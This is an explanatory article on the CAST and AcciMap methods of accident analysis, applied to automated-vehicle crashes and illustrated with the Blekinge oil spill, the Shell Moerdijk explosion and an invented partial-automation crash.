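# Applying CAST and AcciMap to accidents involving automated vehicles and other autonomous systems

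## Automated vehicles and the ways accidents are explained

AcciMap and CAST are two methods for explaining why an accident happened. Both trace causes beyond the people and machines directly involved to the companies, regulators, rules and design decisions around them. An AcciMap is a diagram that places those decisions, actions and conditions on levels, from government down to equipment, and links them by cause. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) treats safety as a matter of control, so the analyst works out who or what was meant to keep a process safe and why that control was inadequate. AcciMap is based on ideas that the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen set out in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, devised CAST and explains the ideas behind it in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026).

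Researchers have applied both CAST and AcciMap to crashes of automated vehicles. The methods are attractive because these crashes can be harder to explain by driver error. After an ordinary crash, investigators can usually get some kind of answer by asking what the driver did wrong. When software does part or all of the driving, the person in the front seat may be a customer, an employee or a passenger, and engineers and managers may have made the important choices months earlier.

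### Who drives and who supervises

The common vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can run at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 a minute later. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, summarises what the human and the system do at each level. Up to Level 2 the human drives and monitors. At Level 3 the system drives, but the human must take over on request. At Level 4 the system drives within limited areas and needs no human driver, and at Level 5 it does so on every road. SAE International uses the term "automated driving system" only for Levels 3 to 5. Automatic emergency braking is not on the scale because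 it acts only for a moment.

In partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises, watching the road and staying ready to take control "with or without warning", as *Levels of Automation*, from the carmakers' Alliance for Automotive Innovation, puts it. Phil Koopman, who writes on automated-vehicle safety, thinks everything at this level depends on whether the driver can intervene effectively when needed. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, he also says that manufacturers can have a strong commercial incentive to blur the line between a supervised car and a driverless one, and that a driver who mistakes the first for the second will watch the road less.

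From outside, a test vehicle with a safety driver looks much like a partially automated car. Its developer is building an automated driving system that should eventually need nobody at the wheel, and until then employs a person to watch and take over when needed. The work resembles supervising partial automation, but the safety driver is an employee whom the company chose and trained. The company also sets the length of the shift and can check whether the driver is watching the road. The software is unfinished, and engineers may change it between shifts.

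Nobody aboard a driverless robotaxi has to drive. Any remaining human supervision comes from company staff working remotely, and the 2021 revision of J3016 added terms for this remote support (SAE International, *SAE revises levels of driving automation*, 2021). Passengers are also losing the option of grabbing the wheel. ABC News reported in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) that US federal regulators were clearing the way for robotaxis with no steering wheel and, eventually, no brake pedal.

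In J3016, SAE International assigns each role by the design of the system, regardless of what the person in that role actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is still the driver. This establishes whose job it was to watch the road, but not why they stopped, and an investigator can get far into a crash investigation without noticing that these are separate questions.

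### Accidents as chains of events

The oldest way to explain an accident is as a chain of events, each causing the next. Heinrich's Domino Model of 1931 is the classic example, in which removing one domino keeps the rest standing. Fault tree analysis, developed at Bell Laboratories in the early 1960s, is a more careful method of the same kind. The analyst starts from the loss and works backwards through the failures that could have caused it, alone or in combination, until each branch ends in a single part or act. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues trace this history and observe that such methods break an accident into pieces and so tend to identify a faulty component or a human error.

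Leveson considers many later models to be the same chain of events drawn differently. *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* puts the "Swiss cheese" model in this group. In that model, an accident happens when the holes in several layers of defence line up. Stanton and colleagues view it more favourably and list it among the ideas that helped to spread the study of whole organisations.

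The car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Described as a chain of events, the accident happened because a deckhand overslept and did not close the doors, the bosun did not check them, and the captain was in a hurry to leave the dock. An investigator who wants a "root cause", the one event from which the rest followed, will find one among the actions of those few people. Leveson calls this selection arbitrary, and investigators keep making the same choice for reasons that have little to do with the facts of any one case.

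The crew is nearly always part of the chain of events, so an investigator can pick out something they did. Their rule-breaking is also easy to find. Rasmussen points out that nobody follows work rules to the letter (civil servants can strike simply by doing so), which means that after any accident somebody will turn out to have broken a rule by following normal practice. He is therefore not surprised that accident reviews name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80 per cent of cases. Management decisions tend to be left out, because competitive pressure or the design of a cockpit display is hard to record as an event at a particular time. Finding a root cause also reassures people that they know what to fix. Leveson calls this "root cause seduction", a phrase she borrows from the researcher John Carroll, and adds that a narrow chain can suit powerful interests who would rather the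 investigation did not reach them.

In aviation, for example, the report on an American Airlines Boeing 757 that crashed at Cali, Colombia, listed as a cause the crew's failure to go back to basic radio navigation when computer-assisted navigation became confusing and demanded too much work. Designers of future aircraft would surely learn more from asking why it became confusing during a critical phase of flight.

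Chain models have some use, and their critics don't quite claim otherwise. An analyst can include a regulator's decision in a fault tree, and Stanton and colleagues accept that any analyst could include any level of the system. They object to what the methods prompt people to look for. Leveson also judges a model by a practical test, which is whether it gives the most useful explanation for preventing the next loss.

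### A crash in which every part works

The chain works less well for accidents in which nothing breaks. Suppose a driver has owned two cars from one maker, both with partial automation. In the old car, touching the brake suspended the speed control but left the automated steering on. In the new car, touching the brake switches off both, because the design team reasoned that a driver who brakes wants full control. The driver brakes lightly on the motorway to let a lorry merge. The automated steering switches off and a chime sounds at the specified volume, but the driver, who has heard many chimes from this car, takes it for something else. The road bends, and the car goes straight on into the barrier.

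The brakes, chime and software all worked, and the driver did what had been safe for years. The problem was that the software had recorded the driver as steering, while the driver believed the car was. Each held what Leveson calls a process model, meaning what a controller (any person, organisation or program meant to keep a process safe) takes to be true of the thing it controls. A police report would probably attribute the crash to the driver, who did fail to steer.

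Leveson describes a real accident of this kind, in which a Tupolev Tu-204 landed in Moscow in 2012. The aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The system therefore kept the thrust reversers shut, as its logic required for an aircraft in the air. The pilots believed the reversers were opening and commanded high engine power to stop sooner. The power drove the aircraft forwards, off the runway and into a highway embankment.

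Leveson argues that software makes this kind of accident more common because it doesn't wear out or break as a valve does. It does what its developers intended, but that can turn out to be unsafe where people use it. To account for such accidents, she sorts causes into three levels. The lowest is what happened, which in the invented case is that a car leaves its lane. The middle level is the conditions that produced it, here a brake pedal that works differently in two models and a chime that has too many meanings. The top level is why those conditions could exist, which might be that nobody at the company was assigned to compare the new model's behaviour with the old one's. Fixing the chime helps owners of that car, while fixing the top-level cause would also catch mismatches in future features.

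### Rasmussen's picture of drift

Rasmussen's group at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark began by studying control systems for hazardous plants. From accident records, the group found that it also had to study operators, then the people who planned the operators' work, then managers, and finally the law. In his 1997 paper, Rasmussen drew all of these as one system. Legislators make laws, regulators and industry associations turn the laws into rules, companies turn the rules into policy, and managers and staff turn the policy into plans and actions. The hazardous process is at the bottom. Information is supposed to travel back up through logs, incident reports and reviews. In this model, safety is the work of people at every level, which academic disciplines miss because each studies only one level.

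Rasmussen's diagram of the Zeebrugge accident shows the difference. It includes the ship's stability analysis, the equipment added to the ship, the loading habits of truck companies, excess passenger numbers, the design of the berths at Calais and Zeebrugge, the decision to transfer the ship to that route, standing orders and time pressure. People in separate departments made these choices at different times, each trying to keep costs down in their own area. None of them could see the combined effect, which left the ship with little safety margin by the time a deckhand was involved.

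Rasmussen explains why the margin shrinks with his best-known idea, which describes everyday work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Past one the company goes broke, past another the workload becomes unbearable, and past the third the work is no longer safe. People inside the space are always trying small variations, which he compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas, but the variations are not quite random because management pushes away from the financial boundary and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move practice towards the safety boundary, even if no one decides to be less safe. At a company testing automated vehicles, a shift might grow by half an hour, a daily check might become weekly, or someone might turn down an alarm because it sounds so often.

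Layers of protection hide the movement toward the boundary of safe operation, because breaching one of several defences has no visible effect. People carry on, and the other defences erode in the same way until an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour sets off the accident. Rasmussen argues that if that person had acted differently, something else would very likely have set it off another day. He expects safety campaigns to counter the movement only while they last, and people to adapt to wider safety margins until they have used them up. He prefers to make the boundary visible to the people working near it and let them learn to handle it. He also notes that technology changes faster than management, and management faster than law. By his figures, US regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed rules, which is slow compared with software that changes weekly.

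Rasmussen's evidence for drift comes from court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, and from years of field studies. The disasters are persuasive as histories, but the list leaves out companies that faced the same pressures and never had a disaster. The cases therefore make it plausible that drift comes before major accidents, but they provide much less evidence about how often drift leads to one.

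Later researchers condensed the framework into seven principles. Stanton and colleagues take their wording for road crashes from earlier work by Salmon and Lenné. In substance:

1. A crash has several contributory factors; a single bad decision or action does not explain it.
2. The decisions and actions of many people produce it, and road users are only some of them.
3. The factors interact, and the interaction has effects that no one person or component has alone.
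4. Actors and events at different levels of the system are poorly joined up.
5. Communication and feedback between the levels are poor or missing.
6. Practice at several levels moves over time from safe to unsafe, under financial and other pressures.
7. Triggering events at several levels combine, and together they can be catastrophic although each would be unlikely to do much harm by itself.

The seventh principle makes most sense when read together with the sixth. Rasmussen denied that major accidents were coincidences of independent failures, because the same pressure had been at work on everyone involved. Read alone, the seventh principle can sound like a description of bad luck, with several unlikely things happening on one day.

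AcciMap and STAMP both grew out of this thinking. STAMP, Leveson's accident model and the theory behind CAST, treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019), an RAC Foundation guide for policymakers, names Rasmussen's framework as the theoretical basis of both. In *Rasmussen's legacy* (2017), Leveson describes using his ideas in safety modelling, though her own account of STAMP starts from systems theory, a field that goes back about a century. Rasmussen's 1997 paper still clearly resembles STAMP. It calls risk management a control task and tells the analyst to identify the controllers, their objectives, what they are able to do and what information reaches them. The paper also includes an AcciMap of a lorry accident that spilled oil into a drinking-water supply.

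### Cause and blame

Both methods treat a cause as something that helped to bring the accident about. Blame is a judgement that somebody did wrong and ought to answer for it. Either can exist without the other. The design team in the invented example contributed to the crash by making a defensible choice about a brake pedal, but it is far from obvious that any of them did wrong. A drunk driver may deserve blame for driving drunk even if the crash resulted from a tyre failure that no sober driver could have handled.

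Explaining an accident and assigning blame for it get mixed up more on the road than elsewhere. When Stanton and colleagues wrote, about 1,700 people a year were dying on UK roads, and Britain had specialist bodies to investigate air, sea and rail accidents but none for road crashes. The police investigated those, and police officers have to consider whether someone committed an offence. Critics of road crash investigation, including Stanton and colleagues, have complained that it concentrates on what drivers did.

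Leveson's example of how to separate the two is a 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. The operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot and did not respond to alarms, which makes them look at fault. But they had no training in starting up the plant, alarms were normal during a start, and the instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Everyone, including the designers, believed that the chemicals involved could not react with each other. Replacing the operators and changing nothing else would therefore have left the next start-up about as dangerous, even if they acted badly.

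Tracing the causes of an accident as far up as the legislature does not mean that no one is responsible for it, because CAST and AcciMap are not meant to replace courts. A court can still find that a company neglected a duty, and the higher levels of an analysis may contain evidence of that. But including a regulator in an AcciMap means only that something the regulator did or did not do contributed to the accident. Showing that this was unlawful, or even unreasonable given what people knew at the time, takes a separate argument.

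## How an AcciMap is built

After his 1997 paper, Rasmussen returned to the AcciMap in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000), a book he wrote with Inge Svedung for the Swedish Rescue Services Agency. They intended the diagram for redesigning systems, not for allocating responsibility. An AcciMap should include every decision-maker who could have changed the course of events by departing from usual practice, even one who broke no rule. The book applies the method to six accidents, including the Zeebrugge ferry disaster.

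The road accident that Rasmussen used in 1997 illustrates the method well. It happened on 18 January 1994 in Blekinge, southern Sweden, on a narrow, winding road beside a stream called the Mieån. Heavy snow began at 9:00. A road crew spread salt at 9:15, but the road was still slippery at 10:30, when the driver of a lorry and trailer carrying 30 tons of diesel oil found another lorry blocking the way. He was going too fast to stop under control. The trailer went into the ditch, tipped over and hit a boulder, which opened three of the tank's four sections. About 15 cubic metres of oil ran along the ditch into a marsh next to the stream.

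The stream supplied two fish farms and, 25 kilometres downstream, the water intake of Karlshamn, a municipality of 28,000 people. Oil reached the intake four days later, and Karlshamn drew its water from elsewhere for two months. The accident cost about 10 million Swedish kronor in total. A police officer could reasonably have attributed the accident to speed.

### Evidence and actors

An analyst begins with the available evidence about the accident, such as official reports, interviews and recordings. Rasmussen and Svedung worked from the county's report on the spill and numbered their notes, so readers can trace many of the boxes in the diagram back to the evidence.

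The next step is to draw the Actor Map, which has the same levels as an AcciMap but shows only the people and organisations that could have influenced the accident, without events or causal links. For the invented crash in which touching the brake switched off the automated steering, the Actor Map would include the driver, the design team, whoever chose the warning chime, the dealer who handed over the car and the regulator that writes the rules for steering systems. Drawing it before the AcciMap makes the analyst ask about people whom the crash report may not mention.

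Rasmussen and Svedung started with AcciMaps of several similar accidents, merged them into a generic AcciMap, and extracted the actors from that. Their Actor Map for the transport of dangerous goods in Sweden, which they used to decide whom to interview, contains seven ministries, along with road authorities, trade unions, and the companies that make the tanks or run the terminals. Stanton and colleagues present the Actor Map before the AcciMap, which suits an analyst explaining a single crash.

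### Choosing the levels

The standard AcciMap has six levels. The table gives some of the factors in the oil accident that belong on each.

| Level | What it holds | Factors in the oil accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government policy and budgeting | National transport policy |
| 2 | Regulatory bodies and associations | Rules for carrying dangerous goods; design regulations |
| 3 | Local government and company management | Regional development plans; the haulage company's policy and practice |
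| 4 | Technical and operational management | Scheduling of the transport; planning of road maintenance |
| 5 | Physical processes and what people did | Driving too fast for the snow; loss of control; rupture of the tank |
| 6 | Equipment and surroundings | Snowfall; narrow road; boulder at the roadside |

Analysts choose the number of levels for convenience. A version for UK road crashes has eight, and Rasmussen and Svedung used five for the 1988 rail collision at Clapham Junction in London. The best-known simplification, in Branford, Hopkins and Naikar's *Guidelines for ACCIMAP Analysis* (2009), has four. They standardised the method because earlier users had drawn their maps differently. Their top level, "external", covers government and regulators, and the next, "organisational", covers company and operational management. Below these are a level for physical events and people's actions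 and, at the bottom, the outcome. Equipment and surroundings have no separate level.

Fewer levels make factors easier to place, but they put a law and a regulator's failure to enforce it on the same level, although different people would have to fix them. A factor is external if the organisations involved could not control it, so the boundary between "external" and "organisational" also depends on which organisation the analyst has in mind. This is simple enough with a haulage company, but a driverless taxi may involve a software developer, a carmaker and a fleet operator, and a decision made inside one of them is external to the others.

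Igene, Johnson and Long (2021), in *An evaluation of the formalised AcciMap approach for accident analysis in healthcare*, list the guidelines as nine steps. The analyst sets up a blank map, identifies the outcome and the contributory factors, chooses a level for each factor, words the factors properly, draws the links, fills gaps in the chains, checks the logic and writes recommendations. They tried the procedure with 15 safety staff from the Scottish health service, who worked in three teams. After an hour of training, all three teams produced a map within the two hours they had to analyse a case in which a hospital had operated on the wrong patient. The participants generally found the method intuitive, though some doubted that it was as easy to use as the root cause techniques they knew.

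### Which factors to include

Rasmussen and Svedung build each map around a critical event, the moment when a hazard is released. In Blekinge this was the rupture of the tank. They drew one map of what led up to it and another of what followed. Crash investigators often neglect what happens after the critical event, but it mattered in Blekinge. The driver's alarm reached the emergency centre 39 minutes after the crash, the rescue crew arrived 41 minutes after that, and ice and turbulent water later defeated the attempt to stop oil spreading down the stream. The second map therefore includes boxes for the driver's condition, his means of communication, and the budget and location of the rescue service.

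According to *The AcciMap approach*, a handout from the oil and gas industry group HPOG, any other factor belongs on the map if the accident would not have happened without it. The analyst starts at the bottom with the physical causes and the actions of the people on the scene, then looks for what contributed to each of them at higher levels. HPOG acknowledges that this search could in theory continue indefinitely. It should stop when a reader can follow how the accident came about, but every chain should reach at least the organisational level.

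Rasmussen and Svedung instead want factors "sensitive to improvement", and say outright that a truthful representation of the facts is not the standard for the map. For example, they took 19 numbered notes on the oil accident from the county's report and other documents, covering the road, the weather, the traffic, local risk plans and the rescue. None of the notes deals with the haulage company's finances or how it scheduled its drivers, but the map has boxes for competition, income criteria, company policy and transport scheduling.

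That is defensible if the map is a "conversation piece", as they call it, to discuss with the people who make such decisions. An analyst would take it to the haulage company and ask how it schedules deliveries in snow. As an explanation of this accident, however, those boxes are guesses about what usually influences a lorry driver's speed, and they look just like the boxes that rest on evidence except that they have no note numbers. A reader of any AcciMap needs to know which criterion the analyst used, because the second one will nearly always put more boxes in the upper levels.

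HPOG tells analysts to write "inadequate training" rather than "training" in a box, so that the reader can see what should have been different. Rasmussen and Svedung's own boxes often just name a topic, such as "Company policy & practice", which avoids blame but doesn't show what was wrong with the policy. HPOG's wording is more useful, although a page full of "inadequate" and "failed to" can start to read like a list of accusations. HPOG's handout limits this by keeping individuals out of the upper levels, where it uses "inadequate pilot training" without naming the pilot.

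AcciMap also has no built-in list of factor types, so two analysts may describe the same factor differently, or one may not think to look for it. Stanton and colleagues count this as a weakness because the flexibility it allows also raises doubts about whether different analysts will agree. Branford found in a thesis that analysts' results differed even with written guidelines.

Researchers have responded by writing lists of contributing factors. *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap* (2017) describes one for organised outdoor activities, with 14 codes for the actors, equipment and context, divided into 107 specific factors. Others have made schemes for heavy goods vehicle crashes, and there is now one for UK roads. With a shared list, an analyst can add up factors across many crashes, which is hard when every map uses different terms. But a list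 reflects the accidents its makers knew about. One written for lorry crashes would probably have codes for fatigue and vehicle maintenance but perhaps none for a software update that changed what a pedal does, so an analyst could file the update under the nearest familiar heading.

### Drawing the links

A line from one box to another is a causal claim. HPOG requires that the second factor would probably not have happened without the first, and that it follows directly from the first, with no missing step between them.

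An effect can have several necessary causes. In the Blekinge accident, the tank would probably have held if someone had cleared the boulders from the roadside, although the trailer would still have tipped over. A line from "boulders left at roadside" to "tank ruptures" therefore passes the test. So does a line to the rupture from the tank's poor resistance to impact, since a stronger tank might well have survived the boulder.

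In December 1993, a month before the accident, the regional government had called for prompt measures to make this stretch of road safer. A line from that call to the rupture fails the first condition, because without the call the same lorry would still have been on the same road in the same snow. The box should instead read "Safety measures not yet carried out on road 29", which would pass because clearing the roadside was one such measure.

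A line drawn directly from national transport policy to the rupture does not meet the second condition. Policy may have affected how much oil went by road, and so how many tankers used this road, but the map has to show those steps so that a reader can question each one.

A recent change should be linked to an event only if it helps explain that event. If a car crashed a week after a software update, many people would suspect the update. But if pressing the brake pedal already switched off the automated steering in the same way before the update, the update cannot explain why the steering went off, and the line between the two should be removed.

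The result depends heavily on how strict the first condition is. A looser version requires only that the later event would have been less likely without the earlier one. About 300 heavy vehicles a day used the road in Blekinge. With half as many, another lorry would have been less likely to be blocking the way, so traffic passes the looser test. It is doubtful whether traffic passes HPOG's version, because a single stranded lorry was enough to block the way. Traffic fails the strictest version, used in Why-Because Analysis, under which the later event could not have occurred without the earlier one if everything else had been unchanged. *Why-Because Analysis of the Glenbrook, NSW Rail Accident* (Ladkin, 2005) compares a Why-Because Analysis with Andrew Hopkins's AcciMap of the same collision, in which a commuter train ran into the back of a long-distance train near Sydney.

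This affects the upper levels most. Budgets, competition and staffing usually make many accidents a little more likely, and analysts can rarely say that a particular crash would not have happened without them. The strict test therefore leaves the map nearly empty at the top, while the looser test lets in almost anything. HPOG's "probably" is a compromise, but HPOG also requires every chain to reach the organisational level, which pushes analysts to find an organisational cause even when the evidence is weak. This is a reasonable prompt for an investigator who can still ask questions, but it is riskier for someone working from a finished report, who may have nothing to go on but a general belief that organisations matter.

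### Reasons and drift

A basic AcciMap shows that someone made a decision and what resulted, but not why the decision seemed sensible. Rasmussen and Svedung deliberately simplified the decision box until it held only the decision's side effect on the accident. The Blekinge AcciMap, for example, has a box for the road-selection recommendation but no explanation of why tankers were still using the road.

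An analyst can write the reason into the box, as in the Clapham Junction map. A technician had left an old wire connected in the signalling, and a separate count of the wires would have found it. The testing engineer did not know the count was his job. The instruction requiring it had arrived in his tray without explanation, and he thought his superiors expected only a test of whether the signal worked. He also could not easily leave for the relay room because he was needed at the phone. These reasons make "wire count not done" look less like carelessness. But the map is much harder to read, because it has paragraphs where the oil map has two or three words.

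Their other answer is to find out the reasons after drawing the map, by interviewing the people on the Actor Map about their normal work. They then add an InfoMap, which shows who tells what to whom, and look for weak points in the communication. This adds a lot of work and requires access to the organisations. In CAST, asking what each controller believed is part of the analysis itself.

An AcciMap is also static and shows everything at once, whereas drift happens over months or years. Stanton and colleagues find that drift is the only one of the seven principles drawn from Rasmussen's work that AcciMap cannot cover. They say the method would need some way of animating the change.

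Rasmussen and Svedung's notes on the Zeebrugge disaster record that the company's ships had put to sea with their doors open at least five times before. They also record that captains had written to managers about overloading and about the lack of a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. One manager asked in reply whether they needed a light to tell them that the storekeeper was "awake and sober". The diagram shows all this as boxes with no dates, so a practice that had been getting worse for years looks the same as a mistake made on the day of the disaster.

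An analyst can show change over time by putting dates in the boxes or drawing one map for each period, if the records go back far enough. Feedback is harder to show. HPOG requires every arrow to point down towards the outcome, so the map cannot show a loop in which, for example, drivers stop reporting false alarms, managers conclude that the alarm works, and the alarm stays as it is. The analyst can record "false alarms not reported" as a factor, but the map then leaves out how the problem sustained itself. Rasmussen and Svedung write, in the same book that explains how to draw AcciMaps, that causal explanations cannot be used for systems with feedback and adaptation. They would probably defend the map as only a first step towards studying how information moves.

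AcciNet is a more recent method in the same family and, judging by its name, uses a network instead of a stack of levels. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (2021) tests it alongside AcciMap and CAST, so researchers treat it as a separate method rather than a new way of drawing an AcciMap. A network can make it easier to follow how factors affect each other, but if the analyst draws it only once, after the accident, it will show drift no better than an AcciMap does.

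### From the map to recommendations

In the last step, according to HPOG's instructions, the analyst goes through the factors, picks out those that somebody could change, control or compensate for, and writes at least one recommendation for each. A recommendation has to state what should be done and who should do it. It should also work no matter who is on duty next time, which rules out "replace the driver". The analyst then groups the recommendations by the party responsible.

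For the oil accident, the results might look like this:

- **Equipment and surroundings:** the road authority clears the boulders from the roadside.
- **Physical processes and what people did:** the haulage company gives drivers a way to raise the alarm at once after a spill.
- **Technical and operational management:** its schedulers hold tankers back during heavy snow.
- **Local government and company management:** the region and the hauliers agree on a route away from the stream.
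- **Regulatory bodies and associations:** the regulator requires tanks that can survive a rollover.
- **Government:** ministers pay for improvements to roads that carry dangerous goods past a town's water supply.

The recommendations near the top would protect more people, since a rule about tanks applies to every tanker in the country, but they tend to rest on weaker causal links. It is fairly certain that this boulder mattered and much less certain that a larger road budget would have removed it by January 1994. Whoever receives the list may reject some of the recommendations as impractical or too expensive, which HPOG expects.

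Rasmussen and Svedung warn that changes based on one AcciMap will very likely be ad hoc, so they merged several into a generic map built around a critical event broad enough to fit them all. For road transport of dangerous goods, that event was loss of control of the cargo, whether the cause was a rollover, a fire or a collision. A generic map requires several well-investigated accidents of the same type, which may not exist yet for a new technology.

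## How a CAST analysis is done

A CAST analysis relies on the STAMP model to explain how accidents are prevented. Leveson presented STAMP in a 2004 paper and in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), and published a handbook on CAST in 2019.

### Safety as control

STAMP treats a system as safe as long as it stays within limits called safety constraints. For example, two aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart, and a machine must have no power while its access door is open. Controllers enforce these constraints. A controller takes control actions, such as pressing a brake pedal, and gets feedback about what the process is doing. It uses the feedback to update its process model, and chooses its next action based on that model.

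For example, cruise control can have a wrong process model even when every part works. The software calculates the car's speed from how fast the wheels turn, compares this with the speed the driver set, and adjusts the throttle. If the owner fits larger tyres, the wheels turn more slowly at any given speed, so the software underestimates the car's speed and holds it above the set speed.

The same control loop describes management. In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, Leveson matches its parts to terms managers already use. Responsibility belongs to the controller, authority is the set of control actions it can take, and accountability works through feedback. A head of testing who can cancel shifts but never learns how tired the safety drivers are has authority without feedback, and will probably cancel too few of them.

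Besides orders, Leveson counts maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance, the courts, workplace culture and individual self-interest as forms of control. By that standard, a bonus for test miles driven is a control, though it may undermine the constraint that safety drivers should be alert.

In STAMP, Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, whereas engineers usually calculate it from the probability and severity of failures. A CAST analysis therefore doesn't estimate how often an accident will recur.

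### How control goes wrong

Leveson lists four types of unsafe control action. The invented crash, in which touching the brake switched off the automated steering, includes examples of the first two.

- **A controller does not give an action that is needed.** The driver does not steer when the road bends.
- **A controller gives an action that creates a hazard.** The software switches off the steering when nobody else is steering.
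- **The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.** A warning sounds only after the car has left its lane.
- **The action lasts too long or stops too soon.** A driver brakes for a queue and lets go of the pedal before the car has slowed enough.

A controller can also give the right command without the system carrying it out. When an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw, its software registered that the aircraft was still in the air, as in the Tupolev accident in Moscow. The software did not carry out the pilots' command for reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. For the same moment, an analyst would record that the pilots gave a correct command that had no effect and that the software did not give a needed one.

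Unsafe actions often result from a process model that does not match reality. The model may have been wrong from the start because of poor training or a software flaw, or it may have become wrong because feedback was missing, incorrect or late. Controllers who share a task can also hold different process models, which is especially dangerous in an emergency.

### Assembling the facts

The handbook's method has five parts, which Joel Parker Henderson, in *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a summary written by a software developer, gives as follows:

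1. Assemble the basic information.
2. Model the safety control structure.
3. Analyse each controller.
4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole.
5. Write recommendations and a plan for checking them.

Leveson's analysis of the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant is a good illustration, although she wrote it before the handbook. She wrote it for a European Union exercise that ran in 2016 and 2017 and based it on the Dutch Safety Board's report.

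The explosion happened in Unit 4800, which used hydrogen and a catalyst to turn a by-product into a useful product. Staff had just replaced the catalyst pellets, which they did every three or four years, and were restarting the unit. They had to soak the pellets in liquid ethylbenzene and warm the unit before adding hydrogen. The unit exploded while they were warming it.

In the first part, the analyst sets the boundary of the system, which in Leveson's analysis included the plant and the health and safety of workers and the public. The analyst then names the hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. Leveson named people's exposure to toxic chemicals as one hazard and an explosion or fire as the other. The analyst then derives constraints from each hazard. For an explosion or fire, the chemicals had to be under control at all times, workers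 had to be warned and protected, and there had to be an effective means of responding to a fire.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Assignment 3*, a student exercise, includes the hint that a hazard should describe the whole system and not the behaviour of one component. For the invented crash, the hazard could be "the car leaves its lane without the driver intending it". "The automated steering switches off" would be too narrow, because the analyst would be assuming that the steering is to blame and leaving out a driver who steers badly with the automation off.

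The analyst then lists the events and raises questions about them instead of drawing conclusions. At Moerdijk, an automatic device shut the pipe to the flare, the chimney that burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped gas in the reactor while the pressure was rising. Leveson asks whether anyone noticed during design that keeping liquid out of the flare conflicted with releasing gas from the reactor, and if so, why neither the design nor the procedures dealt with the conflict.

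The last piece of basic information is an account of the physical loss. The flow of nitrogen was too low to spread the ethylbenzene properly, and in the last hour the flow of ethylbenzene to the second reactor twice fell almost to zero. Some pellets dried out, and ethylbenzene reacted with the barium chromate in them, giving off heat that could not escape from the dry zones. The hot spots then set off a reaction with copper oxide, which released gas. Within two minutes the pressure rose from a normal 7 bar to more than the reactor could withstand, which was at least 93 bar.

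No physical control failed until the reactor and a separation vessel burst. The relief devices worked, but their designers had not planned for pressure that rose so fast. There were also too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots. An ordinary engineering investigation would find much of this. Leveson says her physical analysis differs from the usual kind mainly because it looks at more than failures.

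### Drawing the control structure

Next the analyst draws the safety control structure as it was at the time of the accident. The European Union and Dutch government agencies are at the top of the Moerdijk diagram. Below them are Shell Global, the plant's executives, its operations and safety managers, the operators, the process control system (the software that runs the equipment) and finally the chemical process. The diagram also includes Shell Projects and Technology, which held the licence for the process, and the catalyst's supplier. A separate branch covers the emergency services and public health.

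The analyst lists each controller's responsibilities and possible control actions, and draws labelled arrows for its commands and feedback. An arrow in a control structure shows who can direct or inform whom, and is there even when nothing goes wrong. In an AcciMap, a line means that one thing helped to cause another. Because arrows in a control structure show these channels, a missing arrow can be a finding. In the invented crash, for example, the design team may have had no feedback on what drivers did in the seconds after they touched the brake.

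The diagram can also include feedback loops, which HPOG's rules for AcciMaps exclude. Leveson usually draws one hierarchy for development and another for operation, with information passing between them. In her view, Rasmussen's model covers only operations and treats engineering as an input. Modelling both is an advantage for automated vehicles, whose developers may still be changing the software while people are using it.

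Leveson did not know how Shell organised its safety work, so she inferred the responsibilities from the accident report, Shell's website and her knowledge of the industry. She admits that her diagram "almost surely" does not match Shell's actual structure, but argues that this makes little difference because somebody ought to have had each responsibility. This is a fair defence of the recommendations, since a company can assign a missing task to whoever suits it. It is a weaker defence of her explanations of why people acted as they did, because an executive and a safety engineer would have had different information and pressures.

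### One controller, entry by entry

The third part takes most of the effort. The analyst begins with the controllers nearest the physical process and moves up. For each one, the analyst records its responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the flaws in its process model and the context in which it acted.

The Moerdijk operators took several unsafe actions. The table shows the entries for one of them, with the question Leveson left open.

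| Entry | The operators at Moerdijk |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | Keep the process within safe limits; adjust gas and liquid flows during the start-up; avoid heating the unit too quickly |
| Unsafe control action | Added heat by hand when the temperature was already rising steeply |
| Process-model flaw | Believed that the reactors were warming too slowly and that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst |
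| Context | The design data set a limit of 30°C per hour, but the work instructions left it out, and the operators and a process engineer agreed on 50°C. The screens showed temperatures but not how fast they were changing. Software neither controlled nor monitored the heating rate. Neither the panel operator nor the team leader had restarted this unit after a catalyst change before. |
| Open question | What study, if any, had anyone made of the demands that a start-up placed on the operators? |

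The operator noticed the slow warming at about 21:00 and added heat about half an hour later. The unit exploded at 22:48. The operator's situation explains actions that would otherwise look reckless. The operator was trying to reach an agreed heating rate with only a fluctuating graph to go by, and was doing by hand what software did during normal production. The heating then overshot the agreed rate, and the operator did not step in because nobody expected fast heating to harm the unit.

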